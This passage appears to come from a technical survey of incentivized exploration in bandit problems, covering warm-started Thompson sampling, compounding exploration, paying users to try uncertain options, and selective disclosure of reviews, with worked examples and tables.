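Suppose users know as much about option 1 as if they had seen 70 successes and 30 failures. Option 2 is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The prior means are 0.7 and 0.5. The probability that option 1's true success rate is below 0.5 is only about 2 in 100,000, so g is about 0.00000026. Even with unlimited data on option 1, the platform could send only about one user in 770,000 to explore option 2, although option 2 has a 30% chance of being better.

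The number of users needed to explore every option can grow exponentially with the number of options. Mansour and colleagues' algorithm explores options in order of their prior means and keeps track of the best one so far. To get users to try the tenth option, the platform has to hide exploratory recommendations among those it makes because the tenth looks better than the previous nine, and such cases may be very rare.

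Sellke and Slivkins reduce the performance lost to the need to give users incentives to explore. They show that a standard algorithm doesn't need to hide its exploration once the platform has enough early data, and they find a faster way to collect those data.

### Thompson sampling after a warm start

The standard algorithm is Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best. It does not work if used from the start. In the running example, option 2 has a 50% chance of being better whether user 1 finds a 0.2 or a 0.8, so Thompson sampling would recommend it to user 2 half of the time either way. She would learn nothing about option 1 from the recommendation and would ignore it.

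She would have a reason to comply if the platform also had data on option 2. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, for independent values, Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible after a *warm start*, a stock of early outcomes for every option. The number of outcomes needed per option is

N = C × log(1/q) / a²,

where C is a constant, q is the smallest prior probability that any given option is the best, and a is the smallest *expected advantage* of one option over another, E[max(v(i) − v(j), 0)].

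The proof compares what users gain from good advice with what they lose through the platform's errors.

1. Suppose a user is told to take option i and considers option j instead. Thompson sampling recommends i exactly as often as i is likely to be the best. Her expected gain from complying, multiplied by the probability of the recommendation, therefore equals the platform's estimate of v(i) − v(j), added up over the cases where i really is the best.
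2. If the platform's estimates were exact, this sum would be at least a × P(i is the best).
3. After N outcomes per option, the estimates are typically off by about 1/√N. These errors can reduce the sum by at most about P(i is the best) × √(log(1/q)/N).
4. Once N passes the threshold, the gain is larger than the possible error.

In the running example, a is 0.2 and q is 1/2, so N is about 17 times the constant C, which the paper does not specify. If all options have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling needs no warm start, because users have no initial preference to overcome.

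The length of the warm start, N, grows slowly with the number of options, K. If the options' priors come from a fixed finite list and every option passes the test for being explorable, N grows at most in proportion to K. If users have only weak beliefs about the success rates, N grows like log K, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of an option's chance of being the best, and no option's chance is then much smaller than a fixed power of 1/K.

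The platform must fix in advance when it will switch to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, users could infer something about the results from the timing and might stop following its recommendations. Koh and Li's silent period must have a fixed length for the same reason.

After the switch to Thompson sampling, regret is of order √(KT), which is close to the best possible. Incentives now add a fixed amount to regret, at most one unit for each user who arrives during the warm start, and no longer multiply the regret that comes later.

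### Collecting the warm start

The remaining question is how many users must arrive before the platform has N outcomes for every option. The platform could pay for these outcomes, but Sellke and Slivkins give an algorithm that obtains them through recommendations alone. It relies on exploration making further exploration easier, as user 2's discoveries did for user 3 in the model of Kremer and colleagues. For two options, the algorithm works roughly as follows.

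1. The platform waits for a rare event in which users want to try option 2 for their own sake, such as a long run of failures by option 1. By also exploring at random with a tiny probability, it ensures that it has data on option 2 with some probability p, whatever the true values are.
2. If it has these data, it recommends whichever option did better. Later users do not know whether the data exist, but the possibility makes a recommendation of option 2 worth at least λp more to them, where λ is about a tenth of option 2's expected advantage.
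3. The platform uses this extra value to explore in a further share λp of cases. The probability that it has data on option 2 rises from p to p × (1 + λ).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches 1.

Since p grows exponentially, a very small starting value does little harm. If λ is 0.1, p rises from one in a million to certainty in about 145 rounds.

The table applies both methods to the example of a well-known option 1 and a new option 2. The figures follow from the formulas in the two papers.

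| Users' past experience of option 1 | Users needed per trial of option 2, hidden exploration | Users needed per trial of option 2, compounding method |
|---|---|---|
| 70 successes, 30 failures | 770,000 | 9,200 |
| 140 successes, 60 failures | 7.6 billion | 17,000 |

Doubling the evidence about option 1 multiplies the first figure by about 10,000 but does not quite double the second. The compounding method is still slow because it collects trials in batches, which the theorem requires to be larger than a thousand in this example. The total comes to many millions of users, so the result is more useful as a guide to which priors are manageable than as a procedure for a platform to follow.

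### When the warm start takes too long

The compounding method helps if only one option is well known. Sellke and Slivkins show with a short argument that no method is fast if users have strong beliefs about two options and think one is clearly better.

1. Whenever users take option 2, it must look at least as good to them as option 1. Adding this up over all users, option 2's total advantage over option 1 must be at least zero on average.
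2. The best the platform can do is to have all T users take option 2 when it is better, and only one user when it is worse.
3. So T × E[max(v(2) − v(1), 0)] must be at least E[max(v(1) − v(2), 0)].

Suppose users' beliefs are equivalent to having seen 70 successes and 30 failures for option 1, and 50 of each for option 2. Option 2 is then so unlikely to be better that T must be at least about 5,500 to guarantee that it is tried even once. If users have twice as much evidence about both options, T must be at least about 900,000. In general, the number of users needed grows exponentially with the amount of evidence behind users' beliefs.

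The number of options matters less, with one exception. If every option might be worth more than the highest prior mean, the time needed to collect a given number of outcomes per option grows only in proportion to K. If some option cannot be worth that much, the time may grow exponentially in K. Suppose one option is worth at most 0.5, and each of its many rivals has a prior mean of 0.6. A user who is told to take that option could instead pick a rival at random. She complies only if the rivals' average might well be below 0.5, which becomes exponentially less likely as their number grows. But such an option is almost never the best one, so little is lost if nobody tries it. This makes it a less serious problem than strong but mistaken beliefs about two leading options.

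### Options described by features

So far, the options' values have mostly been independent. A platform with a million products cannot collect a warm start for each, and it shouldn't have to if similar products have similar values. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) describes each option by d features and assumes that its value is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights.

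The proof for independent options fails here, because good news about one option may be even better news for another. Sellke gives an example with three options:

- Option A has one unit of the first feature.
- Option B has minus one unit of it.
- Option C has 1.8 units of the first feature and 0.6 of a second.

Both weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so all three options have a prior mean of zero and user 1 follows any recommendation. If user 1 tries A or B, the platform learns only about the first feature. If it then recommends A to user 2, she infers that the first feature is probably good and prefers C, which has more of it. Thompson sampling thus works for user 1 but fails for user 2, which cannot happen with independent options.

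Sellke proves that Thompson sampling nevertheless becomes incentive-compatible if the early trials cover all combinations of features well enough. For user t, every direction of the feature space requires an amount of data of order d⁴ × log t, ignoring factors that depend on the prior and on how different the options are. This amount doesn't depend directly on the number of options. The theorem assumes a prior that spreads the weights evenly over a convex region around zero.

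Collecting these early trials can still take time exponential in d. In another of Sellke's examples, only two of the options involve the last feature, and users initially expect the others to be better. Users would try one of these two only if all the other features together looked almost worthless, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as d grows.

*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) shows that the problem disappears if the options form a smooth range. It assumes that any mixture of features is available up to a fixed total size, so the options fill a ball. A rough example is a radio station that can adjust its mix of genres by any small amount. A little new information usually leaves the best option unchanged when options are few and distinct, but on a ball it moves the best option slightly, and the platform can use these small shifts to explore further.

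1. The platform starts with the option that looks best and learns its value well.
2. It then creates a message after which the features it has already explored have an expected value of zero. A user who gets this message has no reason to prefer those features, so she is willing to try a new one.
3. The outcome gives the platform a little information about the new feature. The best option given that information includes a small amount of the feature, so later users will accept it.
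4. Their outcomes reveal more about the feature, and the amount that users will accept at least doubles. The platform repeats this until it has enough data, and then moves on to another unexplored feature.

The message in step 2 may have an exponentially small probability, but repeated doubling makes up for that, so the number of users needed grows only as a power of d. Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes. When they add Thompson sampling afterwards, the combined algorithm is only approximately incentive-compatible, so a user might gain slightly by choosing an option close to the recommended one.

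### Combinations of options

A platform may recommend several things at once, such as the articles on a news page, the items in an outfit or the roads that make up a route. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) studies this case in a model where the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, and the platform sees how each part turned out.

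The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten articles out of twenty. The user can also choose any available combination instead of the recommended one, so she may keep most of the recommendation and replace the one part she suspects is there for exploration.

Hu and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible after a warm start for each part, so the platform does not need to try every combination. If the parts have independent values with priors from a fixed list, the number of outcomes needed per part grows as a power of the number of parts. The exponent is slightly above 3 in the best case and higher if parts are very unlikely to be nearly worthless, because a combination can be the best only if the parts it leaves out are worth little.

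Their methods for collecting the warm start may need a number of users exponential in d, or even in d³. Sellke adapts the compounding method so that the time grows only as a power of d, divided by a measure of how far the platform can persuade a user to include a particular part. If users are very hard to persuade, that measure is close to zero and the time is still long.

### Sequences of decisions

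A recommendation may also be a plan with several steps, where each decision depends on what has happened so far. If a plan has ten steps, with two choices and two possible results at each step, the user may have to choose in 1,023 different situations, so there are 2^1023 possible plans. Slivkins notes that hidden exploration does not scale to problems of this size.

Max Simchowitz and Slivkins studied this case in *Incentives and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences. Hu and colleagues, who build on the paper, say it provides an incentive-compatible algorithm for initial exploration, the stage that corresponds to collecting a warm start.

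### Users with different tastes

If the platform can see how users differ, hidden exploration needs little change. Mansour and colleagues allow for information about the user that both she and the platform know, such as her age or past purchases. The bandit algorithm then learns which option suits which kind of user.

Some kinds of user may never be willing to try some options, whatever the platform does. In their 2019 paper on heterogeneous users, Immorlica and colleagues therefore aim to explore every pairing of user and option that any policy could explore, and to give the best recommendations possible with that knowledge.

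When the platform can see users' tastes, differences in taste help it explore. In the version of the running example where option 1 is worth at least 0.55, nobody can be persuaded to try option 2. But if a few users get an extra 0.3 from option 2, then without any information they expect 0.8 from it and about 0.72 from option 1, so they try it unprompted. The platform learns what option 2 is worth and can recommend it to everyone else when it is excellent.

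Immorlica and colleagues find that when tastes are private, diversity of tastes can limit what the platform can explore, because it cannot tell whether a good outcome means that the option is good or that this user happens to like it. If users report their tastes, the platform can explore as much as if it observed those tastes directly.

### Users whose choices affect each other

*Bayesian Exploration* (2016), by Mansour, Slivkins, Syrgkanis and Steven Wu, extended the model to several users who arrive at once and whose payoffs may depend on what the others do. For example, a driver's travel time depends on how many others take the same road.

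Suppose two drivers set out at the same time, and a new road is probably faster than the old one if only one of them takes it, but slower if both do. Each driver then wants to take the new road only if the other does not. If the platform made its two recommendations independently, it would sometimes send both drivers down the new road and sometimes neither. It does better to pick one driver at random for the new road and send the other down the old one.

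Mansour and colleagues explain that the platform therefore has to choose all the recommendations together. Following her recommendation must be each user's best choice, given what it implies about past outcomes and about the advice to everyone else, and assuming that the others follow theirs. Game theorists call this a *Bayesian correlated equilibrium*. Here too, some choices may be impossible to explore, so Mansour and colleagues aim to explore every choice that an incentive-compatible policy can reach.

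## Models of payments for trying uncertain options

A platform that can pay its users can persuade them to explore without knowing anything they don't, by offering each explorer enough to make up for the payoff she expects to lose. In the running example under full transparency, if user 1 finds that option 1 is worth 0.8, user 2 expects to lose 0.3 by trying option 2. A payment just above 0.3 persuades her, and her trial reveals option 2's value to everybody, so the platform never has to pay again. If option 1 is worth 0.2, user 2 tries option 2 without payment. The expected payment is therefore 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, however many users arrive. For a thousand users, paying user 2 when necessary cuts regret from about 67 to 0.5.

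Payments can also get users to try an option when no recommendation can. User 1 cannot learn anything from a message, but she will try option 2 if paid slightly more than 0.1. Users will try the restaurant's second branch, which always looks worse by 0.05, if paid slightly more than 0.05.

### How much reward a budget can guarantee

*Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) works out how much a platform must spend when it has no private information. Users see all past outcomes, and each takes the option with the highest sum of expected payoff and payment. To get a user to choose a different option from the one that looks best, the platform has to pay her the difference between their expected payoffs. The platform discounts payoffs and payments by a factor of γ from each user to the next.

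The benchmark, called the optimum here, is the discounted total payoff under a planner who chooses for everybody. Frazier and colleagues ask when payments worth a share b of the optimum can guarantee a share ρ of it, whatever the options are like. Frazier gave the answer in the abstract of a talk at the MIT Operations Research Center (2016), *Incentivizing Exploration*:

- If √b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ, the platform can guarantee ρ.
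- If √b + √(1 − ρ) < √γ, it cannot.

The table shows the payments at the boundary, as a share of the optimum.

| Guaranteed share of the optimum | Payments if γ = 0.5 | Payments if γ = 0.9 | Payments if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| 75% | 4% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 15% | 40% | 46% |
| 99% | 37% | 72% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

At γ = 0.9, the platform needs payments equal to 40% of the optimum to guarantee 90% of it, and payments equal to 90% to guarantee all of it. Without payments, the platform can guarantee only 1 − γ, or 10%.

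### The policy that reaches the limit

A simple randomized policy gives the best guarantee. At each step, the platform lets the user choose freely with probability p, and otherwise pays her to take the option that a planner's strategy calls for. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) restate and extend the argument for this policy in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*.

1. Let x be the expected payoff of the option that looks best, and y that of the option the strategy calls for. A user who chooses freely gets x. A paid user gets y from the option, and costs the platform x − y.
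2. Suppose the platform counts each unit of payment as a loss of λ units of reward. The average step then yields px + (1 − p)y − λ(1 − p)(x − y).
3. This is at least y as long as p ≥ λ(1 − p). The extra payoff from free choices then covers the cost of the paid ones.
4. The platform therefore gets at least what the strategy would have earned, but more slowly, because the strategy advances only on paid steps. The delay has the same effect as a lower discount factor, η = (1 − p)γ/(1 − pγ).
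5. The platform uses the strategy that is best for η. Frazier and colleagues prove that lowering the discount factor from γ to η leaves at least a share ((1 − γ)/(1 − η))² of the optimum. Combining this with the previous steps, reward minus λ times payments is at least a share 1 − pγ of the original optimum.

For the 90% guarantee at γ = 0.9, λ is 1/2 and p is 1/3. The formula in step 5 gives 70%, which is the 90% reward minus half of the 40% payments. *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) mentions citizen science as an application. Birdwatchers prefer places with reliable sightings, and an organizer with a limited budget could pay for some trips elsewhere and let the birdwatchers choose the rest.

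### Why no policy can guarantee more

The proof of the limit uses a family of problems called "Diamonds in the Rough". In one of them, option 1 always gives a reward of 1, and there are infinitely many other options. Each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of giving every user who chooses it a reward of about 143,000, and otherwise gives nothing. An untried option has an expected reward of 1/7, so a user needs a payment of 6/7 to try one.

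At γ = 0.9, a payoff that lasts forever is worth ten times its first instalment. A trial is therefore worth 10/7 on average, compared with 1 for using option 1 again, so a planner would keep trying new options until one succeeded.

| Policy | Share of the optimum | Payments as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 70% | 0% |
| Pay for a trial two-thirds of the time | 90% | 40% |
| Always pay for a trial | 100% | 60% |

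All trials cost the same, and a failure reveals nothing about the remaining options, so better timing cannot save money. With a budget of 40%, the platform can therefore get at most 90% of the optimum here. Changing the size of the rare prize gives the other points on the boundary. For instance, if the expected payoff of a new option is just below 1, a platform that never pays gets about 10% of the optimum.

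Most problems require much smaller payments than the formula gives. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and an endless line of users, users get 93% of the optimum without any payments. A single payment of 0.1 to user 1, equal to 1.3% of the optimum, raises this to 100%. The formula is useful to a platform that knows almost nothing about its options, but it greatly overstates the likely cost for a platform that knows its options are few and reasonably similar.

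### Users who value money differently

Frazier and colleagues assume that a unit of money is worth a unit of payoff to everybody. Han and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, a professional photographer is less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount. If a user values each unit of money at r, the platform has to pay her the expected loss divided by r.

The platform may have some information about r, perhaps from a user's past purchases. Suppose again that γ is 0.9 and λ is 1/2. If all users value money fully, the platform can guarantee 70% of the optimum after subtracting half of its payments. If half of the users instead value money at only a quarter of its face value, and the platform can tell who they are, the method of Han and colleagues guarantees 62.5%. The platform pays all the users who value money fully to follow the planner's strategy, but only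 one in six of the others.

A platform that cannot tell users apart can make everybody the same offer. Users who care enough about money accept, and the rest choose freely. The platform loses less this way than one might expect, because the best policy leaves some users to choose freely anyway, and refusals can replace the coin toss that would otherwise select them. Han and colleagues prove that more informative signals about users never reduce the guarantee.

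### Users with different tastes

Differences in users' tastes can make payments almost unnecessary. In *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018), each option has several attributes, and users weight them differently. The platform knows how tastes vary in the population but not any individual user's tastes. It offers a payment for choosing an option only if few users have chosen it so far and the next user is unlikely to choose it without one.

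Chen and colleagues prove that if each of N options is the favourite of at least a share p of users, total payments are at most of order N² × e^(2/p), which does not depend on the number of users. A few bad early reviews can drive away even the people an option would suit best. Once paid trials have corrected the option's record, those people come back, and their choices keep the record accurate without further payment. If tastes fall into a limited number of types, total regret also stops growing with the number of users.

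The exponential factor is about 55 if every option is the favourite of half the users, but about 485 million if each is the favourite of only a tenth. A power of N and 1/p replaces this factor if the platform knows p or if tastes fall into distinct types. The result does not cover options that are nobody's favourite, and a platform with millions of products will have many of them.

*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) models a platform that pays users to try uncertain options. Users differ, and the platform does not know the current user's characteristics, but its payments per user still shrink towards zero. In the paper's tests on real data, the greedy algorithm with no payments also does well. Paid methods consistently beat it only on some artificial data, so a platform should check whether its users already explore enough before it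 starts paying them.

### Total payments when outcomes are noisy

*Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) studies users who have no prior and choose the option with the highest average past payoff. To get a user to take a different option, the platform pays the difference between the two options' averages.

These payments differ from regret. Suppose two options are worth 0.9 and 0.1, but after twenty observations their averages are 0.1 and 0.9. The platform must then pay a user 0.8 to take the better option, even though her choice causes no regret. If it pays nothing, she takes the worse one, which causes a regret of 0.8.

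Wang and Huang prove that total payments need to grow only as the logarithm of the number of users, T. Their simplest method uses UCB1, the optimistic algorithm from the section on transparent platforms.

1. UCB1 scores an option by its average plus a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where t is the number of users so far and n is the number who took that option.
2. It picks an option with a lower average only if the bonus makes up the difference. The payment therefore never exceeds the bonus, which shrinks as the option gets more trials.
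3. An option that is worse than the best by Δ gets at most about 8 log T / Δ² trials. Adding up the bonuses gives total payments of at most 8 log T / Δ for that option.
4. The platform may also have to pay for the best option while its average is misleadingly low, which at most doubles the total.

With two options, a Δ of 0.1 and a million users, the bound is about 2,200, or 0.002 per user. For a thousand users it is about 1,100, which is more than their maximum total payoff, so the bound is informative only for large platforms.

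No method can do much better in general. An algorithm with low regret must try each inferior option a number of times that grows with log T, and Wang and Huang give examples in which each trial requires a payment of roughly Δ. They also simulated 10,000 users and nine options worth between 0.1 and 0.9. A version of Thompson sampling that alternated with the greedy choice had the lowest regret and payments. For another algorithm, which explored at random, spending less on exploration led to higher regret.

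These small payments per user are consistent with the 40% in the model of Frazier and colleagues. Wang and Huang hold the options fixed as the number of users grows, so the cost of learning about them is spread over more people. In the model of Frazier and colleagues, discounting makes early users count for most of the total, and in the worst cases there is always another option to try.

An option's popularity can also make further payments unnecessary. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021) models users who are more likely to choose options that others have already chosen. The platform pays for trials until it has identified the best option, then pays users to take that option until it has enough of a lead to remain the most popular. Both regret and payments again grow as log T.

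### Paid users who report too favourably

A discount may lead a customer to give a better review. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models this by adding a *drift* to the feedback of paid users. The drift is zero without a payment, never falls as the payment rises, and is at most a constant ℓ times the payment. Neither the platform nor later users can separate it from the true payoff, so an inferior option might look best, and users might keep choosing it after the payments stop.

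Suppose everyone knows that option 1 is worth 0.8. The platform pays 0.3 to user 2 for trying option 2. She finds that it is worth 0.6 but reports 0.9. User 3 believes her and takes option 2 without payment. He gets 0.6 and reports it honestly. This lowers the average report for option 2 to 0.75, so user 4 goes back to option 1 and the exaggeration misleads only user 3.

Liu and colleagues prove that regret and payments still grow only as log T when the platform uses UCB1, Thompson sampling or an algorithm that explores at random less and less often. With UCB1, payments shrink as an option gets more trials, so the exaggerations shrink too. After n trials, the average exaggeration is at most of order ℓ/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is the rate at which ordinary noise averages out. Drift multiplies the main term of the regret bound by (ℓ + 1)² and that of the payment bound by ℓ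 + 1. If users exaggerate by as much as they are paid (ℓ = 1), the main term is four times as large for regret and twice as large for payments.

The proof depends on small payments causing only small exaggerations. A reviewer who adds half a star for any gift, however small, does not fit the model. Trials of rebates and coupons could test whether real reviewers behave this way.

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, extend the model to options whose values change over time and prove that regret and payments can both still grow more slowly than the number of users. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to infinitely many options, described by d features, where similar options have similar values. The platform picks an evenly spaced grid of options, runs UCB1 on the grid and pays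 users to follow it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret and payments are both of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where T is the number of users. For a million users, this is 10,000 with one feature and about 63,000 with three.

The spacing of the grid matters a lot. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated 20,000 users whose exaggerations were about half of their payments. The table shows their results for options with one feature.

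| Options on the grid | Regret | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,774 | 52 |
| 17 | 223 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 6,663 | 3,822 |

A platform with only three options may have none close to the best possible one, while a platform with 100,000 has more options than users and learns little from the trials it pays for. An algorithm that starts with a coarse grid and refines it only around promising options might do better, but Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether payments would stay low.

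### Charging later users for early evaluations

The people who benefit from early trials can pay for them. In the simplest game from *The Market for Evaluations*, the first person to try the product loses 1 on average and the second gains 5, so if the second pays the first 3, each gains 2. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a computerized market that pays early evaluators and charges later users for the evaluations.

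The market can also get the right person to go first. In the second game, the two players gain more in total if the one with less at stake tries the product first, but he would rather wait. He gains 5 if the other player goes first and has an expected loss of 1 if he does, so he needs a payment of at least 6 to go first. The other player gains 20 on average by going second and 10 by going first, so he will pay up to 10. Any price between 6 and 10 makes both better off. With more people, the subsidies must also depend on the evaluations so far, because the first results affect how many more are worth buying.

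Avery and colleagues want such a market to have three properties: people take part voluntarily, everyone faces the same prices, and the payments balance. They find that a market can have any two of these, but not always all three. For example, suppose that the first person to try a product loses 6 on average, and that the result is worth 5 to a second person and 2 to a third. The trial is worthwhile, since 5 + 2 is more than 6. But no single price covers the loss, because a price of 2 raises only 4 from the two later users, and a price of 5 raises only 5, all from the second person. The market has to charge them different prices, force the third person to pay more than the result is worth to her, or find money elsewhere.

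### Payments compared with withheld information

The running example shows who bears the loss from exploration under each approach. The regret figures are for a thousand users, and the payoffs include any payment.

| Policy | Total regret | Expected payment | User 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency, no payments | about 67 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Best recommendations, no payments | 0.53 | 0 | 0.6 |
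| Full transparency, paying user 2 when necessary | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hiding user 1's outcome and paying user 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Paying user 1 to try option 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Users 2 and 3 bear the loss from exploring when the platform only makes recommendations, but with payments and full transparency the platform bears it and no user is worse off than before. Each user from the third onwards gains about 0.067, so a tiny fee on later users would cover the platform's loss of 0.2.

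Payments also require less trust. User 2 can see the past outcomes and the money, so she doesn't have to understand a recommendation rule or believe that the platform follows it. Unlike a recommendation, the payment still works if a friend has told her what user 1 found. Chakarov and colleagues give an example in which a recommendation policy fails once some users know past outcomes. The platform can repair the policy in that example, but only because it knows which users have that information.

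To set payments, the platform has to know how much users expect to lose by trying an uncertain option. In *Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Bandits under Information Gap* (2021), the platform and its users judge options by different features, so they can draw different conclusions from the same outcomes. A payment the platform considers sufficient may then be too small for the user. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes newer models in which the paying party has to learn what users want even though they may be trying to mislead it. The platform must also be able to check what it is paying for. Han and colleagues show that payments cannot lead users to the best choices if the platform sees only a user's payoff and not which option she took. A research funder, for instance, may be unable to tell whether a discovery came from an ambitious project or from luck.

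Combining payments with limited information can cost less than using payments with full transparency. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) points out that Frazier and colleagues do not examine limited information. If user 2 in the running example doesn't know what user 1 found, her expected loss from trying option 2 is 0.1, because option 1 may have turned out badly. The platform has to pay her after either outcome, since paying only after a 0.8 would reveal that outcome. The expected payment still falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Papanastasiou and colleagues also find that obscuring past outcomes remains useful when a platform can pay.

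Payments can also replace the slowest part of a recommendation policy. For the option with 70 successes and 30 failures (prior mean 0.7) and its new rival (prior mean 0.5), the compounding method of Sellke and Slivkins needs about 9,200 users for each trial of the new option. If the platform keeps the trial results secret until it has enough of them, it can instead pay slightly more than 0.2 per trial, or about 20 units of payoff for a hundred trials. Once this warm start is large enough, the platform can switch to recommendations and stop paying. Schiffer and Sellke note that paying for initial exploration can avoid waiting times that grow exponentially, but that regulation or ethics may rule it out in some applications.

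## Models with weaker assumptions about trust and knowledge

Recommendations are cheaper than payments, but the policies described so far assume that every user:

- shares the platform's prior and can work out by Bayes' rule what a recommendation implies,
- believes that the platform keeps to its announced rule,
- knows her place in line,
- learns nothing about past outcomes from anyone else, and
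- accepts that some recommendations lower her own payoff for the benefit of later users.

Later models relax these assumptions, usually one or two at a time. Exploration often remains possible, but requires more users or a new assumption.

### Showing reviews instead of giving advice

A user who distrusts a bare recommendation may still trust reviews. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, study a platform that shows each user the choices and outcomes of some earlier users and tells her nothing else. Two rules protect her from manipulation:

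- The platform decides who will see whose reviews before the first user arrives, so it cannot pick reviews that favour one option.
- If a user sees somebody's review, she also sees every review that this person saw. She never has to wonder what hidden information lay behind an earlier choice.

A user can therefore treat the reviews as plain data. In the model, each outcome is either good or bad, and every option satisfies between a third and two-thirds of its users. If a user has seen n outcomes of an option, and n is at least a fixed number N, her estimate of the option's value lies within 1/(16√n) of the average of those outcomes. If she has seen none, her estimate is at least 1/3. If she has seen some but fewer than N, her estimate can be anything. She chooses the option with the highest estimate.

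This covers mild optimists and pessimists as well as Bayesian users with some common priors. But after 25 outcomes, the estimate can differ from the average by only 0.0125, while the model of Banihashem and colleagues allows a difference of 0.2 when η is 1.

The simplest version of the policy works as follows for two options and N = 2.

1. The platform divides the early users into groups of three. Each user sees only the earlier members of her own group.
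2. Sometimes the first two members take the same option and both have bad outcomes. Their reviews bring the estimate for that option close to zero, so the third member tries the other one. Bad luck of this kind ensures that a group tries both options with a probability of at least 1/27.
3. Everyone who arrives after the groups sees all the reviews. Because there are so many groups, these include plenty of outcomes for both options.

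With a hundred million users, the paper's formula gives about 570,000 groups, so fewer than 2% of users see only part of the record.

The method works only if chance gives different groups different results. In the running example, where one trial reveals an option's value, every group would observe the same value, 0.8, so none would try option 2. Stubborn users also weaken the method's guarantee. If N is 10, each group needs 11 members, and the guaranteed probability that a group tries both options falls to about 1 in 177,000.

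Regret is of order T^(2/3), as in Kremer and colleagues' method for noisy outcomes, because the platform again fixes the amount of exploration in advance. Immorlica and colleagues lower this regret by adding a middle level.

1. The platform sorts the early groups into batches and assigns a set of middle users to each batch. These users see all the reviews from their batch and no others.
2. If one option is much better, every batch shows it, and all the middle users choose that option.
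3. If the options are close, chance makes option 1 look better in some batches and option 2 in others. The middle users then choose different options and supply much more data on both.
4. Everyone after them sees everything.

The platform still decides in advance who sees what, but the middle users explore only if the options are close. Adding levels reduces regret further. If each new level drew on separate groups, the number of early groups would multiply with every level, so the platform lets the groups' data overlap. Users in different groups may share old reviews as long as enough of the groups have separate recent ones. The recent reviews are far more numerous, so chance can still favour different options in different groups.

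| Levels | Order of regret | For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| Growing slowly with T | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The constants are enormous, however. With the group sizes in the three-level proof, a platform would need more than about 10^24 users just to fill the middle level. The theorem shows that selective disclosure can in principle match the best bandit algorithms, but a real platform would have to find workable group sizes by simulation.

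Selective disclosure also makes it easier to check whether the platform keeps its word. If Ana is supposed to see Ben's review, an auditor can ask both of them what they saw and check that Ana's list includes Ben's outcome and everything on Ben's list. Immorlica and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit a bandit algorithm like this, because its code is often hard to separate from the rest of the system.

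### Users who compare notes

Both recommendations and selective disclosure depend on users not learning about past outcomes elsewhere. Even a small leak can do a lot of damage if it comes early. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a few celebrities who use the platform first and whose experiences everyone hears about. If bad luck leads the celebrities to settle on the worse option, everyone else sees the same evidence and chooses it too. The number of celebrities needed for this grows only like √(log T).

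Delayed reviews can cause a similar failure. If the first members of a group choose before seeing one another's outcomes, they may all take the same option. Later members then have so much evidence about that option that a few more unlucky outcomes don't change their minds.

Later or more local leaks matter less. The two-level policy still works if the members of each early group also hear from a few friends, provided that different groups have different friends and the friends at most double the group's size.

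Gal Bahar, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz wrote two papers on recommendation policies when information leaks between users. As Chakarov and colleagues describe them, users in the first (2016) observe their neighbours in a social network, and users in the second (2019) each see the choice and payoff of the person just before them. In the network model, the platform can still approach the best possible outcome if nearly all users have few enough neighbours.

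In the running example, letting each user see even one predecessor reveals too much to sustain exploration. If option 1 is worth 0.8, each user sees that the previous one got 0.8 and also takes option 1. A single review would reveal less if outcomes were noisy.

### Users who privately know the past

A platform may not know which users have outside information. Chakarov and colleagues examine this in an example where option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and option 2 has a 40% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Each user has a 50% chance of seeing the entire history, and the platform cannot tell which users have seen it.

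User 1 takes option 1, which has the higher expected value. If it turns out to be worth 0.6, a user who knows this will refuse to try option 2, whose expected value is 0.4. A platform that may give only advice every user would accept, whatever she knows, can therefore never recommend option 2 in this case. The probability that option 1 is worth more than 0.4 and option 2 is worth 1 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average loss is then 0.3. Regret therefore grows by 0.072 per user, or 72 units for a thousand users.

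The platform does much better if it accepts that some users will refuse.

1. If option 1 is worth less than 0.799, the platform recommends option 2 to user 2. These values of option 1 average slightly less than 0.4, so an uninformed user complies.
2. If user 2 refuses, the platform gives the same advice to the next user, and continues until somebody accepts.
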